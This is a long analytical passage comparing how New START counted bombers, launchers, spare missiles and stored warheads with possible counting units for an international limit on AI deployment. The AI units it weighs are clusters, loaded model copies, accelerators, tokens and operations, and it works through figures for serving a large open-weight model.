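Russia may have had a further reason to accept counting each bomber as one warhead. If each had counted as ten, the United States would have needed to cut several hundred warheads elsewhere, most easily by moving them from submarine missiles into storage. That would have left more empty places on American missiles, which the United States could have refilled later. No published record shows that this was why Russia accepted the rule, but Russia did worry about this kind of break-out. Semenov credits the Russian delegation with the treaty's combined limit on deployed and non-deployed launchers, which restricted it.

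It also seems unlikely that Russia forced the low number on the United States. According to Pifer, American negotiators had sought lenient treatment for bombers for some 40 years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought that if either country gained from the rule, it was the United States, which had more nuclear-capable bombers. Kristensen's estimate of hidden weapons, however, implies that Russia gained almost twice as much. Because so little was known about the Russian stores, it is probably not worth trying to settle which country gained more.

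### The case for discounting bombers

The main defence of the rule is that bombers are slow. Pifer says they take eight to ten hours to reach their targets, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for a missile. A government can also recall a bomber after takeoff, and the bomber has to get past air defences, which the treaties did not limit. These factors make bombers a poor choice for a surprise attack, which is why the official American analysis calls them "stabilizing".

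The negotiators justified the discount by the slowness of bombers, which is a good reason to count a bomber's weapon as less than a missile's warhead. But New START put both into one total and had no separate limit on missile warheads, so a country could use every place it saved on bombers for a missile warhead. Counting Ford's 60 bombers as 60 instead of 456 frees 396 places for warheads that could arrive within half an hour.

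START I had guarded against this by allowing no more than 4,900 of its 6,000 warheads to be on missiles. The same proportion of New START's 1,550 would have been about 1,270 warheads on missiles. Kristensen noticed in 2010 that the new treaty had no such sublimit, although he doubted that Russia would use the extra room, because it was retiring old missiles faster than it could replace them.

The rule mattered more to Russia than to the United States. The American total was well under the limit in September 2017. Russia's last declaration was one warhead below the limit, so counting its bombers at even two warheads each would have put it over, though the negotiators would presumably have agreed a higher limit if they had chosen a higher number for bombers. Even Ford, who thought the White House was overselling the treaty, did not regard the bomber rule as dangerous. He wrote that "the sky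 wouldn't fall" even though both countries could load many more weapons on their bombers.

### A fixed number for each AI cluster

Attribution can work wherever inspectors can count containers but not look inside them. AI developers run their models on clusters, which are groups of accelerators wired together to work as one machine. An inspector could count the accelerators in a cluster fairly easily, but developers would be much less willing to reveal what is in the memory, because the weights are among their most valuable secrets. An agreement could instead count every cluster as a fixed number of loaded copies. The arms control writers discussed so far do not propose this, and the figures in the following example are invented.

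Suppose an agreement allows each developer 5,000 loaded copies of large models. (Loaded copies are only one possible unit.) A typical cluster has 10,000 accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each, or 2,000 terabytes in total. Half of that memory holds weights and the rest holds working data, so the cluster has room for 1,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. The parties therefore count each cluster as 1,000 copies, and a developer can have five clusters.

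START I used a similar calculation for missiles. The negotiators feared that a government might test a new missile with only a few warheads to lower its warhead count, so they set a minimum for most new types. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight, which is roughly the payload it can carry, divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it and rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms would count as at least four warheads, because 440 ÷ 100 = 4.4. The negotiators used 40% because fuel, guidance and other equipment take up much of the payload. For a cluster, memory would replace throw-weight, and the smallest model under the agreement would replace the lightest reentry vehicle.

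Developers would soon complain that the rule overcounts. A cluster that trains a new model all year may not serve anyone, yet it would still count as 1,000 copies. Developers might ask for a lower count, as the United States did for bombers, and the parties might agree to count a declared training cluster as 100 copies.

A developer could then declare ten training clusters, which count as 1,000 copies in total, and use the remaining 4,000 for four ordinary clusters. It would be exactly at the limit of 5,000 with room for 14,000 copies. If it declared all its clusters to be for training, it could have 50 of them and room for 50,000. In general, if a container holds c units but counts as only a, a limit of L allows a real capacity of up to

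L × c/a.

The ratio c/a measures how much a developer gains by moving capacity into the undercounted class. It is 10 for these training clusters. For a fully loaded B-52, it was 2 under START I and 20 under New START.

A ceiling like START I's on discounted bombers would help here too. If only N containers can have the discount, at most N × (c − a) units go uncounted, where c is each container's capacity and a is the number it counts as. The same formula gives the 1,500 and 1,440 for bombers. With two discounted training clusters, each developer could leave at most 2 × (1,000 − 100) = 1,800 copies uncounted. A separate limit on ordinary clusters would stop developers from using the saved allowance to add more of them.

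New START didn't need such a ceiling because each bomber also counted toward the limits of 700 and 800, and because bombers are expensive and take years to build. An AI agreement without a limit on the number of clusters would lack the first of these restraints. The parties would also have trouble telling its two classes apart. START I required cruise-missile bombers to look different from the others, but the same accelerators can train a model one week and serve it the next, so it isn't obvious what visible difference the parties could require.

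The fixed number would also go out of date. A bomber's fittings limit how many missiles it can carry, and changing them takes work that inspectors may be able to see. A developer can often compress a model without changing the hardware. If it stores each weight in half a byte instead of one, a cluster that counts as 1,000 copies has room for 2,000. The parties would have to revise the number each time this happened, or limit memory instead of copies.

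## Empty launchers, spare missiles and stored warheads

A missile force always has some equipment that is not ready to fire, such as silos under repair, submarines in dry dock and missiles in depots. START I counted most empty launchers as full. The *START Treaty Definitions Annex* counted nearly every silo as a deployed launcher, except those for testing, training or space launch, and counted its missile as deployed even if the silo was only "considered to contain" one.

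When the United States took its Peacekeeper missiles out of service, the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. So did 96 old launch tubes on four Trident submarines that the US Navy had rebuilt to carry conventional cruise missiles, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles. The rule for stored submarine missiles was even odder, because it required every deployed tube to have a missile on paper. If a submarine was in dry dock with 24 empty tubes and its base had 30 missiles in a bunker, 24 of those missiles counted as deployed and six as non-deployed, although there was no physical difference between them.

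Still, the rule was easy to check, because satellites could count silos and nobody had to find out what was inside. It was also hard to exploit. A government couldn't rush past the limit by filling empty silos, because they already counted as full. New START lost this protection when it began counting only the launchers that held missiles.

### The limit of 800

Under the new rule, a country could lower its count by lifting missiles out of their silos and raise it again by putting them back. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* says the negotiators added the limit of 800 to the two limits Obama and Medvedev had outlined to restrain break-out, in which a country quickly exceeds a treaty limit using items it had lawfully held outside that limit.

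New START limited each country to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers in total, so a country that deployed fewer missiles and bombers could hold more launchers and bombers in reserve. Russia's last declaration listed 540 deployed missiles and bombers, which left room for 260 non-deployed launchers and bombers.

That figure of 260 overstates the danger. If Russia had built all 260 launchers and then filled them, only the last 100 would have broken the treaty, because the first 160 would have brought its deployed total to the limit of 700. Any country that fills all 800 launchers ends up 100 over that limit, wherever it starts. The figure of 100, which people mistake for a cap on reserves, is therefore the most by which a country could exceed the deployed limit without building new launchers or hiding old ones.

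The figures here for the American reserve of these launchers come from *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists. They exclude test launchers, which also counted toward the limit of 800.

| | Deployed | Total | In reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| Submarine tubes | 220 | 280 | 60 |
| Nuclear bombers | 43 | 60 | 17 |
| All | 663 | 790 | 127 |

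Many of the 127 launchers could not have been used quickly. The United States expected to have up to two Trident submarines, with 40 tubes between them, in a long refuelling overhaul at any time. Those tubes were empty but still counted among the 800. The Federation of American Scientists thinks putting missiles back in the 50 empty silos would probably take several years.

The 800 limit succeeded in restricting the number of launchers, but it did not affect how many warheads a country could add to the missiles already in them. Most of the potential for a rapid build-up came from adding those warheads.

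### When a new weapon began to count

Article III set the moment when each kind of new weapon came under the treaty, so that a government couldn't build missiles and keep them outside it until it wanted them. Missiles and mobile launchers came under the treaty when they first left the factory, a silo when its door was installed and closed, a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine first entered the water, and a bomber when its airframe first left the assembly building. Satellites have some chance of detecting each of these events.

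The negotiators also had to decide what counted as one missile, because some missiles travel in pieces. The first stage counted as the missile for types stored and moved in stages, which included every American type. Other missiles travel in a sealed canister that doubles as a launch tube. The canister counted as containing a missile from the day it left the factory until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. This presumption came from START I, and it made sense because nobody had to open a canister to count it.

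A test launcher, a training silo or a launcher at a space launch site counted as non-deployed even with a missile in it. The missile did not count toward the limit of 700, nor its warheads toward the 1,550, though the launcher normally counted toward the 800. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), Russia announced on 12 May 2026 that it had fired a Sarmat, its new heavy ICBM, from a test silo at Plesetsk. If New START had still been in force, that missile would have counted as non-deployed until launch.

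A government could abuse this exception by relabeling working silos as test silos, so the treaty restricted where the exempt items could be and, for some, how many there could be. Test launchers could be only at test ranges. A silo base could have one training silo for each type of missile there. Each country could have no more than ten test bombers. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that this cap was set because inspectors had no right to examine the bombers.

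Under the treaty, American bombers awaiting scrapping or conversion at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona also counted as deployed until the work was finished. Moving a bomber there therefore did not by itself lower the number of deployed bombers counted for the United States.

### Spare missiles

New START did not cap missiles outside launchers. Both countries need spares to replace missiles in maintenance and to use in test flights. The treaty tried to ensure that each government knew where the other's spares were.

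Article IV of New START confined non-deployed missiles to certain types of site, mainly factories, storage depots, repair and loading facilities, test ranges, submarine bases and the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases. Missiles could be in transit between facilities for no more than 30 days per trip. Without that limit, a government could have kept missiles outside these sites indefinitely by describing them as in transit.

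Tracking spare missiles relied on the same unique identifiers and notifications that supported the warhead inspections. In Type Two inspections, inspectors usually compared the spares at a site with the declared numbers and types. They could also visit sites that the host had formally closed, to check that they were still out of use. Keeping a missile in the wrong place was a violation even though the treaty did not limit the total number of spares, so a government could not claim that a secret stock was lawful.

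The two governments also banned systems designed for "rapid reload", which would let a crew fire one missile and quickly load another. Article IV allowed spare missiles at submarine bases, where missile submarines load and sail from, so a spare could be a short distance from an empty tube. The Arms Control Association is therefore a bit generous in describing the permitted storage sites as away from deployment sites.

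### Christopher Ford's objection

Two and a half weeks after the treaty was signed, Ford (2010), in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, saw the missing cap on spare missiles as a serious loophole. He argued that a country could own as many spare ICBMs as it liked, each with as many warheads as its engineers could fit. Those warheads would not count toward the limit of 1,550, which covered only warheads on deployed missiles. A country could therefore prepare to break out of the treaty without violating it until the last few hours.

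Ford worried most about mobile launchers, which Russia was building and the United States did not have. A crew might reload one in under four hours, and Ford imagined a Russian launcher driving through the countryside, followed by a second vehicle carrying reloads. Silos worried him less. Soviet planners had once prepared to decontaminate and reload theirs over a few days during a nuclear war, but an enemy would know where a silo was and would watch it or destroy it.

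Ford read the counting rules correctly, but Article IV would have prohibited his convoy. Mobile launchers could go anywhere, but spare missiles had to stay at permitted types of site except when moving between them. A reload missile that followed its launcher around a forest would have violated that rule even if nobody ever loaded it. Russia could still have lawfully kept spares at a mobile missile base's maintenance facility, and a launcher could have gone back there for one.

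The usual reply to Ford, which the Arms Control Association makes, is that spare missiles matter less when launchers are scarce. The number of missiles a country can fire at once is the smaller of two numbers, its missiles and its launchers:

first salvo = min(missiles, launchers).

A country with 500 launchers and 2,000 missiles can fire 500 missiles at first. The other 1,500 have to wait for launchers that have already fired and survived the enemy's retaliation. Reloads might matter in a long nuclear war, and mobile launchers are the most likely to survive into one. But reloads add nothing to a surprise attack, which was the main concern behind the treaty's limits.

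Ford also claimed that the treaty had a loophole for missiles on trains. The Protocol defined a mobile launcher as an erector on a "self-propelled device", and a railway wagon needs a locomotive to pull it. Ford concluded that rail launchers might fall outside the treaty entirely, whether or not they held missiles, because he thought the Protocol didn't define the general categories of deployed and non-deployed launcher.

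The definitions Ford quotes contradict this part of his argument. The Protocol defined an ICBM launcher as any device for containing, preparing and launching an ICBM, which covers a railway wagon. It defined a deployed launcher as one with an ICBM in it, and its definition of a non-deployed launcher included one without. The American government read the text the same way, and neither the United States nor Russia had rail-based missiles at the time. Ford invited readers to correct him, and he had good reason to look for a gap, because defining a class of weapon by an incidental feature, such as having its own engine, encourages countries to build one without it.

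### Converted tubes and bombers

A launcher counted toward the limit of 800 until the government that owned it had followed agreed procedures to eliminate it or convert it to another use, and had then notified the other government. The United States relied heavily on conversion. It disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines and took some of its B-52H bombers out of the nuclear role.

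When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia's foreign ministry complained that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. It said it therefore could not confirm that the United States had met the limits. The United States replied that it had followed the treaty's procedures.

The dispute was large enough to matter. It involved four tubes on each of 14 submarines, or 56 tubes in all. The American total in September 2017 was exactly 800, so counting those tubes again would have raised it to 856, before adding any bombers. A Trident missile can carry eight warheads, so 56 reopened tubes could hold up to 448 warheads.

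Russia had a point that the US had not permanently eliminated the submarine missile tubes it closed, because the navy can reopen them. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening them, to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty's expiry. The Federation of American Scientists expects significant opposition to the idea inside the government, and thinks the work would take several months, if not years.

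Russia's legal case looks weaker. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes exhibitions at which one country showed the other how a converted launcher or bomber differed from the original. Inspectors could later use those differences to confirm that nobody had reversed the conversion. Such checks would have had little purpose if conversion had to be irreversible. The negotiators seem to have accepted that a government might reverse its conversions and to have relied on inspectors to notice.

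The bombers were probably harder for Russia to verify. The treaty required nuclear and non-nuclear B-52Hs to be distinguishable, but the difference could be one that only an inspector on the ground could see. The United States had also told Russia during the talks that it would keep both kinds at one base. After inspections stopped in 2020, Russia had to take the American conversions largely on trust.

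### Why no treaty limited stored warheads

Russia and the United States argued for years over 56 empty launch tubes, but neither New START nor any earlier treaty between them limited the thousands of warheads in storage. START I did not require any warheads to be destroyed, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out on the twentieth anniversary of its signing, and neither did New START.

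This was partly because stored warheads are hard to count. New START's inspectors never had to search for warheads, because they knew where each missile was and could ask to see its front section. To count stored warheads, inspectors would have to establish which containers in a bunker held warheads, which of those were for long-range weapons, and whether there were others elsewhere. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American nuclear weapons are at 24 locations in 11 states and five or six European countries. Russia had refused to open even the bunkers at its bomber bases.

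Outsiders' estimates are a poor substitute. In March 2026 the US military published its own figure for the Russian arsenal, the first from the US government in more than 30 years. It put the total at about 4,600 warheads, with 2,600 for long-range weapons and "up to 2,000" for shorter-range ones. In response, Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of the shorter-range warheads to 1,794, from 1,477 a year earlier. Most of the change came from the new US figure, so an agreement based on such estimates would have recorded an increase of more than 300 warheads that Russia may never have built.

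Stored warheads also went uncapped because a cap would have shrunk the reserve that the United States, at least, wanted to keep. The Pentagon's 2010 nuclear policy review, which Knox quotes, called these warheads "a technical hedge" in case a type of missile or warhead developed a fault, or relations with other powers collapsed. American dismantlement has also slowed, from an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s to 69 in 2023, so most warheads removed from the deployed force now stay in storage.

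The American position changed. While New START was before the Senate, the Obama administration said the next treaty should cover stored warheads. In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia would accept a freeze on warheads and new ways to verify it. Russia rejected the offer, and the five-year extension in 2021 left the treaty's limits unchanged.

### What the stored warheads are worth now

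With the treaty no longer in force, drawing on reserves is the quickest way for either country to expand its deployed force. The table uses 2026 estimates by the Federation of American Scientists and its staff. The "Now" figures include the weapons at bomber bases, which New START did not count.

| | United States now | United States could add | Russia now | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
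| Bombers | 300 | up to 500 | 200 | hundreds | days or weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 800–900 in theory, 400–500 more realistically | 704 | 200–300 | many months |
| ICBMs | 400 | up to 400 | 892 | about 400 | several years |

Bombers could be armed first because their weapons are already nearby. About 300 American bombs and cruise missiles are at the bomber bases, and trucks could bring most of the rest from an underground store in New Mexico. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days. But nuclear weapons are more exposed to accidents and terrorist attack on a bomber than in a bunker.

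The treaty's expiry made little difference to bombers, which are the fastest to upload. As Knox points out, the counting rule had already allowed the United States to move hundreds more weapons to its bomber bases without violating the treaty.

Submarines take longer because each has to come into port for its extra warheads, and they take turns at sea. Knox estimates that the whole American fleet would take about six months. The American missiles carry four or five warheads each and have room for eight, but filling them all would be a poor use of the missiles, because a captain who wanted to fire one or two warheads would have to launch eight. The Federation of American Scientists therefore halves its theoretical figure to get a realistic one.

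ICBMs are the slowest to upload because crews have to open the silos and refit the missiles one at a time, and the people and equipment are already busy with a delayed modernisation programme. Half of the American missiles can carry three warheads, so a full upload would give (200 × 3) + (200 × 1) = 800 warheads. It would also be strategically risky, because a silo cannot move, and putting three warheads in it gives an enemy a better target and a stronger reason to strike first. Knox says this is why the United States went down to one warhead per missile.

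The totals are more doubtful than the individual rows. Knox calculates that the United States could deploy up to 3,500 warheads in a few years, more than twice the 1,670 in the table. That would use nearly every long-range warhead in the American stockpile and leave nothing for the hedge. Kristensen and colleagues also note that several hundred of the stored warheads are due to retire before 2030.

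Kristensen and colleagues' figures for 2026 show Russia with 1,796 deployed long-range warheads and about 810 in storage, so loading every stored warhead would raise the deployed force by about 45%. They also repeat a 2023 estimate that a full upload could raise it by up to 60%, which their own figures don't support. If Russia filled its ICBMs and submarines first, only 110 to 210 stored warheads would be left for the bombers.

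On these numbers, the United States could add about 1,830 warheads and Russia about 810. This gap helps explain why Russia pressed for a limit on break-out during the talks and kept complaining about converted tubes afterwards. Some analysts think Russia could add thousands more because its factories can make new warheads much faster than American factories can. Knox reports this view but adds that the war in Ukraine may have reduced that capacity. The United States has a legal target of making 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, but officials admit they will miss it. The American advantage will therefore probably last for a few years, but it is uncertain after that.

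TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate shortly before the treaty expired that Russia might begin "a rapid upload campaign". She wanted to keep the limits for another year so that the United States could prepare for China's build-up without also having to deal with a Russian upload. Russia could load its bombers rapidly, but about half of the warheads it could add would go on ICBMs, which would take years.

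For now, Russia says it will keep to all three central limits, including the limit of 800, as long as the United States does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The State Department's Christopher Yeaw called New START a "bad deal" when he rejected Putin's offer.

Upload is slow, which still protects both countries to some extent. If either began adding warheads to its submarines' missiles, the other would have months to respond, far longer than an operator needs to load a stored AI model. But the other country would have to notice first. Without New START's notifications and inspections, each country has to work out from satellite pictures and other intelligence whether a submarine in port is having its missiles repaired or fitted with more warheads.

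## Bringing a stored AI model into service

The United States would need about six months to fill every warhead slot on its submarine missiles. An operator with idle accelerators can load a stored AI model in a minute or two. How much that difference matters depends on what else the operator needs before the model is useful.

Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because the French company Mistral has published the details. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), the company trained the model over roughly two months on 4,000 NVIDIA accelerators. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it put the weights online for anyone to download on 29 October 2026.

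### From a disk to accelerator memory

The size of a weights file is easy to estimate:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Mistral AI's specification page, *Mistral Large 4*, lists 1.05 trillion of them, so at one byte each the file should be about 1,050 gigabytes. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, has a guide also titled *Mistral Large 4*. It lists a version with one byte (eight bits) per parameter at 1,115 gigabytes and a four-bit version at 605 gigabytes. The smallest version uses less than two bits per parameter and is 233 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer.

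Compression makes a model less accurate. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Unsloth checked how often each compressed version ranked the same token first as the original did. The four-bit version agreed 97.8% of the time and the smallest version 90.6%. It is hard to estimate the loss of ability from these figures, because a different token may be a harmless synonym or a mistake that ruins an hour of work.

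Loading the file takes

loading time = file size ÷ read speed.

A server with several fast drives can read 10 gigabytes a second, which loads the eight-bit version in 112 seconds and the four-bit version in about a minute. Loading the eight-bit version from a drive a tenth as fast would take nearly 19 minutes. The serving software also takes some time to start.

The weights have to fit in accelerator memory, along with the working memory the model needs for its conversations:

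accelerators per copy = (weights + working memory) ÷ memory per accelerator, rounded up.

Most of the working memory holds intermediate results for the tokens in each conversation so far, which saves the model from recalculating them for each new token. This memory grows with the number and length of conversations. It has become more important as software agents have spread, because an agent may work through many steps in one session. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) wrote in *AgentX* that such long sessions now dominate traffic on commercial AI services.

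NVIDIA's B200 accelerator has about 180 gigabytes of memory. The four-bit version takes 605 gigabytes, plus 100 gigabytes of working memory, so it needs (605 + 100) ÷ 180 = 3.9 accelerators, which rounds up to four. Stanciuc likewise reports that Mistral's own compressed version runs on four B200s or four of the newer B300s.

The formula gives the minimum number of accelerators, and operators often use more. Mistral's previous large model had 675 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would fit on five H200s, an older NVIDIA accelerator with 141 gigabytes of memory. The standard configuration uses eight in *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the guide to running that model with vLLM, a popular serving program, published by vLLM itself. Servers usually come with eight accelerators, and the extra memory lets the model handle more conversations at once.

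### From one copy to a million users

The calculation needed to produce each token is roughly

operations per token = 2 × active parameters,

because each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Large 4 uses only a small part of itself at a time. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that the model sends each token through four of its 128 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters, plus one that every token shares. That makes 49 billion active parameters (some sources say 52 billion, which includes the layers that turn text into numbers and back). Each token therefore takes about 98 billion operations.

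Suppose a million people use the model at once, each with one coding agent continuously writing 60 tokens a second. The operator uses NVIDIA's GB300 accelerators and keeps none in reserve for breakdowns or busy periods.

The service needs 1,000,000 × 60 × 98 billion, or about 6 × 10^18, operations a second. A GB300 can do roughly 5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so 1,200 of them would seem to be enough, counting only operations.

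They would not be nearly enough in practice, because accelerators spend much of their time moving weights and working memory around, and agents read a great deal more than they write. A benchmark called AgentPerf gives a more realistic figure. According to Forkast, it replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at once without falling below a set speed. NVIDIA describes results at 20 and 60 tokens a second for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model that also uses experts. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per GB300. If Large 4 is about as efficient to serve as DeepSeek's model, a million agents need

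1,000,000 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 17,400 accelerators.

That is more than four times as many as Mistral used to train the model. Wccftech's figures also imply a power supply of about 16 megawatts, but that is less than a kilowatt per accelerator and probably leaves out cooling and other equipment.

The number of accelerators needed depends heavily on what the users are doing. NVIDIA cites data showing that an agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat request. A million people chatting might need only about 1,200 accelerators if they sent requests as often as people using agents.

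At four accelerators per copy, the million-agent service has 4,350 loaded copies. The operator can load them all from a single stored file. Once the first copy is in memory, its machines can send the weights over the network to another group of machines, and then both groups can send them on. If each transfer takes a minute, the number of copies doubles every minute, and 13 doublings are enough because 2^13 = 8,192. The whole service could be loaded in about a quarter of an hour.

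Storing another copy of a model takes a drive that costs a few hundred dollars at most, while loading another copy takes four accelerators that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A shortage of either missiles or launchers can limit how many missiles are deployed, but an AI service never runs out of model files, so the number of accelerators always limits how many copies it can load.

### Files and loaded copies as treaty units

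A treaty could count files, loaded copies, accelerators or the work they do. For the same million agents, these give very different numbers.

| What the treaty counts | Amount needed for a million agents |
|---|---|
| Stored files | 1 |
| Loaded copies | about 240 to 4,350 |
| Accelerators | 17,400 GB300s or 714,000 H200s |
| Output per day | 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10^23 operations |

A good unit should track the danger, but some dangers don't depend on scale. In *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An operator could do that with a few accelerators, and any cap loose enough to permit a commercial service would permit it too. Limits on quantity are better suited to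 harms that require a great many agents, such as attacking thousands of organisations at once or running a huge automated research programme.

Stored files are the worst unit to limit, because one file can serve nobody or a million people and is easy to hide. The count of Large 4 files was meaningless within days of its release because nobody knows how many people have downloaded it. A cap on the number of different models would be no easier to apply, because a developer can change a model slightly and store only the changes, and the parties would have to decide whether that makes a second model.

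A limit on which models may exist would rule out sudden deployment, because a model that nobody has trained has no file to load. But such a limit restricts training, and it gives up the distinction between stored and deployed that made New START's count manageable.

Counting loaded copies, the counterpart of mounted warheads, is a better guide to danger than counting files, but one copy may do far more work than another. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's results partly to connections that let 72 accelerators work as one. An operator could spread one copy of Large 4 across all 72 and use the remaining memory for conversations. At 57.5 agents per accelerator, that copy would serve 4,140 agents, while a copy on four accelerators would serve 230. The million-agent service could then run the same number of agents with about 240 copies instead of 4,350.

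It isn't always clear what counts as one copy of a model. Some operators use one group of machines to read requests and another to write the answers, and each group holds the full weights. The parties could count this as one copy or two, but they would have to specify which in the definitions, as New START's negotiators did for missiles that are transported in pieces.

A treaty that counted copies would also need a minimum model size, or it would cover every small model on every phone. Developers could respond with distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, to stay below that minimum. Size is also a poor measure of ability. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Mistral's Large 4. Yet on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mistral reported scores of 41% for Large 4 and 21% for K3. A treaty that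 counted only models above two trillion parameters would cover K3 but not Large 4.

### Accelerators as a treaty unit

Inspectors can count accelerators without seeing what is in their memory, and the number of accelerators limits how many agents an operator can run. The count is therefore a reasonable guide to the large-scale dangers.

A simple count of accelerators would be badly misleading because newer ones can run far more agents. Wccftech's table gives 1.4 agents per H200, and one GB300 does the work of 41 H200s. Under a cap of 100,000 accelerators, an operator could run 140,000 agents on H200s or 5.75 million on GB300s. The cap would mainly encourage operators to replace their old accelerators.

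The parties could give each type of accelerator a weight, so that a GB300 counted as 41 H200s, but the weights would be open to argument. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that different kinds of agent work need very different amounts of calculation relative to memory, so an accelerator that is excellent for one may be mediocre for another. Whichever task the negotiators used to set the weights, manufacturers could design accelerators that did better on other tasks.

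Compressing the model would also let the same allowance cover more copies. In practice, a copy of Large 4 probably takes eight B200s at one byte per parameter, but only four B200s at four bits per parameter.

Operators could also move work between models. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the accelerators manufacturers are likely to produce from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro. They equate the range for the top models to the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so this comes to between 33 million and 167 million agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro would therefore give an operator between 11 and 57 times as many agents on the same hardware. Whether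 that is more dangerous depends on the job, since a less capable model may be good enough for sending fraudulent messages but useless for designing a better AI system.

A more basic problem with a cap on accelerators "assigned to inference" is that the assignment is only a label, since the same machines can also train models. Much of modern training also involves inference. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. A developer could call a cluster a training cluster and still run inference on it all day. It would be safer to count every accelerator, whatever its owner says it is for.

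### Tokens and operations as treaty units

Counting tokens or operations per day would directly measure the work a copy does, whichever accelerators it runs on. An idle copy would add nothing to the count. But normally only the operator knows these numbers.

Another drawback of counting tokens is that some models need fewer of them to do the same job. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored about the same as GLM-5.3 on a set of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task. Under the same token cap, its users could therefore complete about 1.9 times as many tasks (1 ÷ 0.53). After three more weeks of training, Large 4 scored 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench than the preview version had, with 30% fewer output tokens. A developer could also lower its count without improving anything, by redefining its tokens so that each covered a longer piece of text.

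Negotiators would also have to choose which tokens to count. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at each step, and the model can usually reuse saved results for most of it. In the sessions Quilici and colleagues recorded, more than 95% of the input was reused in this way. Mistral AI charges about a tenth of the fresh input price for reused tokens and about three times the fresh input price for output. If the treaty counted all tokens equally, reused input would make up most of the total but account for little of the work.

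Counting operations avoids some of these difficulties, but it favours models that use few of their parameters at once. If Large 4 used all 1.05 trillion of its parameters for every token, each token would take 21 times as many operations. The parties would also need to say whether a four-bit operation counts the same as an eight-bit one.

A limit on daily output would need a second limit on the rate, because a million agents running for one hour use as many tokens as about 42,000 running all day. The difference matters little for a commercial service, but it might be decisive in a cyberattack, because defenders would have to deal with everything at once.

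On balance, accelerators weighted by performance seem the most practical unit for a main limit, mainly because they are visible. Tokens and operations could serve as a check on what an operator says its accelerators are doing.

### How a fixed hardware limit loosens

New START's three numerical limits stayed the same for 15 years, and their meaning changed little because a warhead in 2026 was about as destructive as one in 2011. By contrast, the meaning of a fixed limit on AI hardware would change every few months.

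Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks has been falling 13-fold a year. In their example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model matched it for about 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is far steeper than their trend, which would give about 47-fold over 18 months. The average is the better figure for planning. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates the average fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

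Some of this 13-fold yearly fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, which would not help an operator whose hardware was capped. Roodman and Bye say the price of AI is falling six times faster than the price of computing power. If they are comparing exponential rates, the price of computing power falls by a factor of 13^(1/6), or about 1.5, each year. That leaves a factor of 13 ÷ 1.5, or about 8.5, for everything else. Most of that factor probably comes from better models and better ways of running them. Some may come from lower profit margins, which would not help a capped operator either.

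A second set of figures gives a much lower estimate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the number of agents the world's AI chips could run grew 4.6-fold while their total computing power grew 2.6-fold. The number of agents per unit of computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold (4.6 ÷ 2.6). This gain comes mainly from hardware, as newer chips have faster memory and better connections. It leaves out most of what developers gain by replacing a model with a smaller one that is just as good.

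The table shows how much more work an operator could do if an agreement fixed the total computing power of its accelerators and each rate continued.

| Source of the improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agents per unit of computing power | 1.8 times | 3.1 times | 5.5 times |
| Falling cost of a given score, without cheaper hardware | 8.5 times | 72 times | about 610 times |

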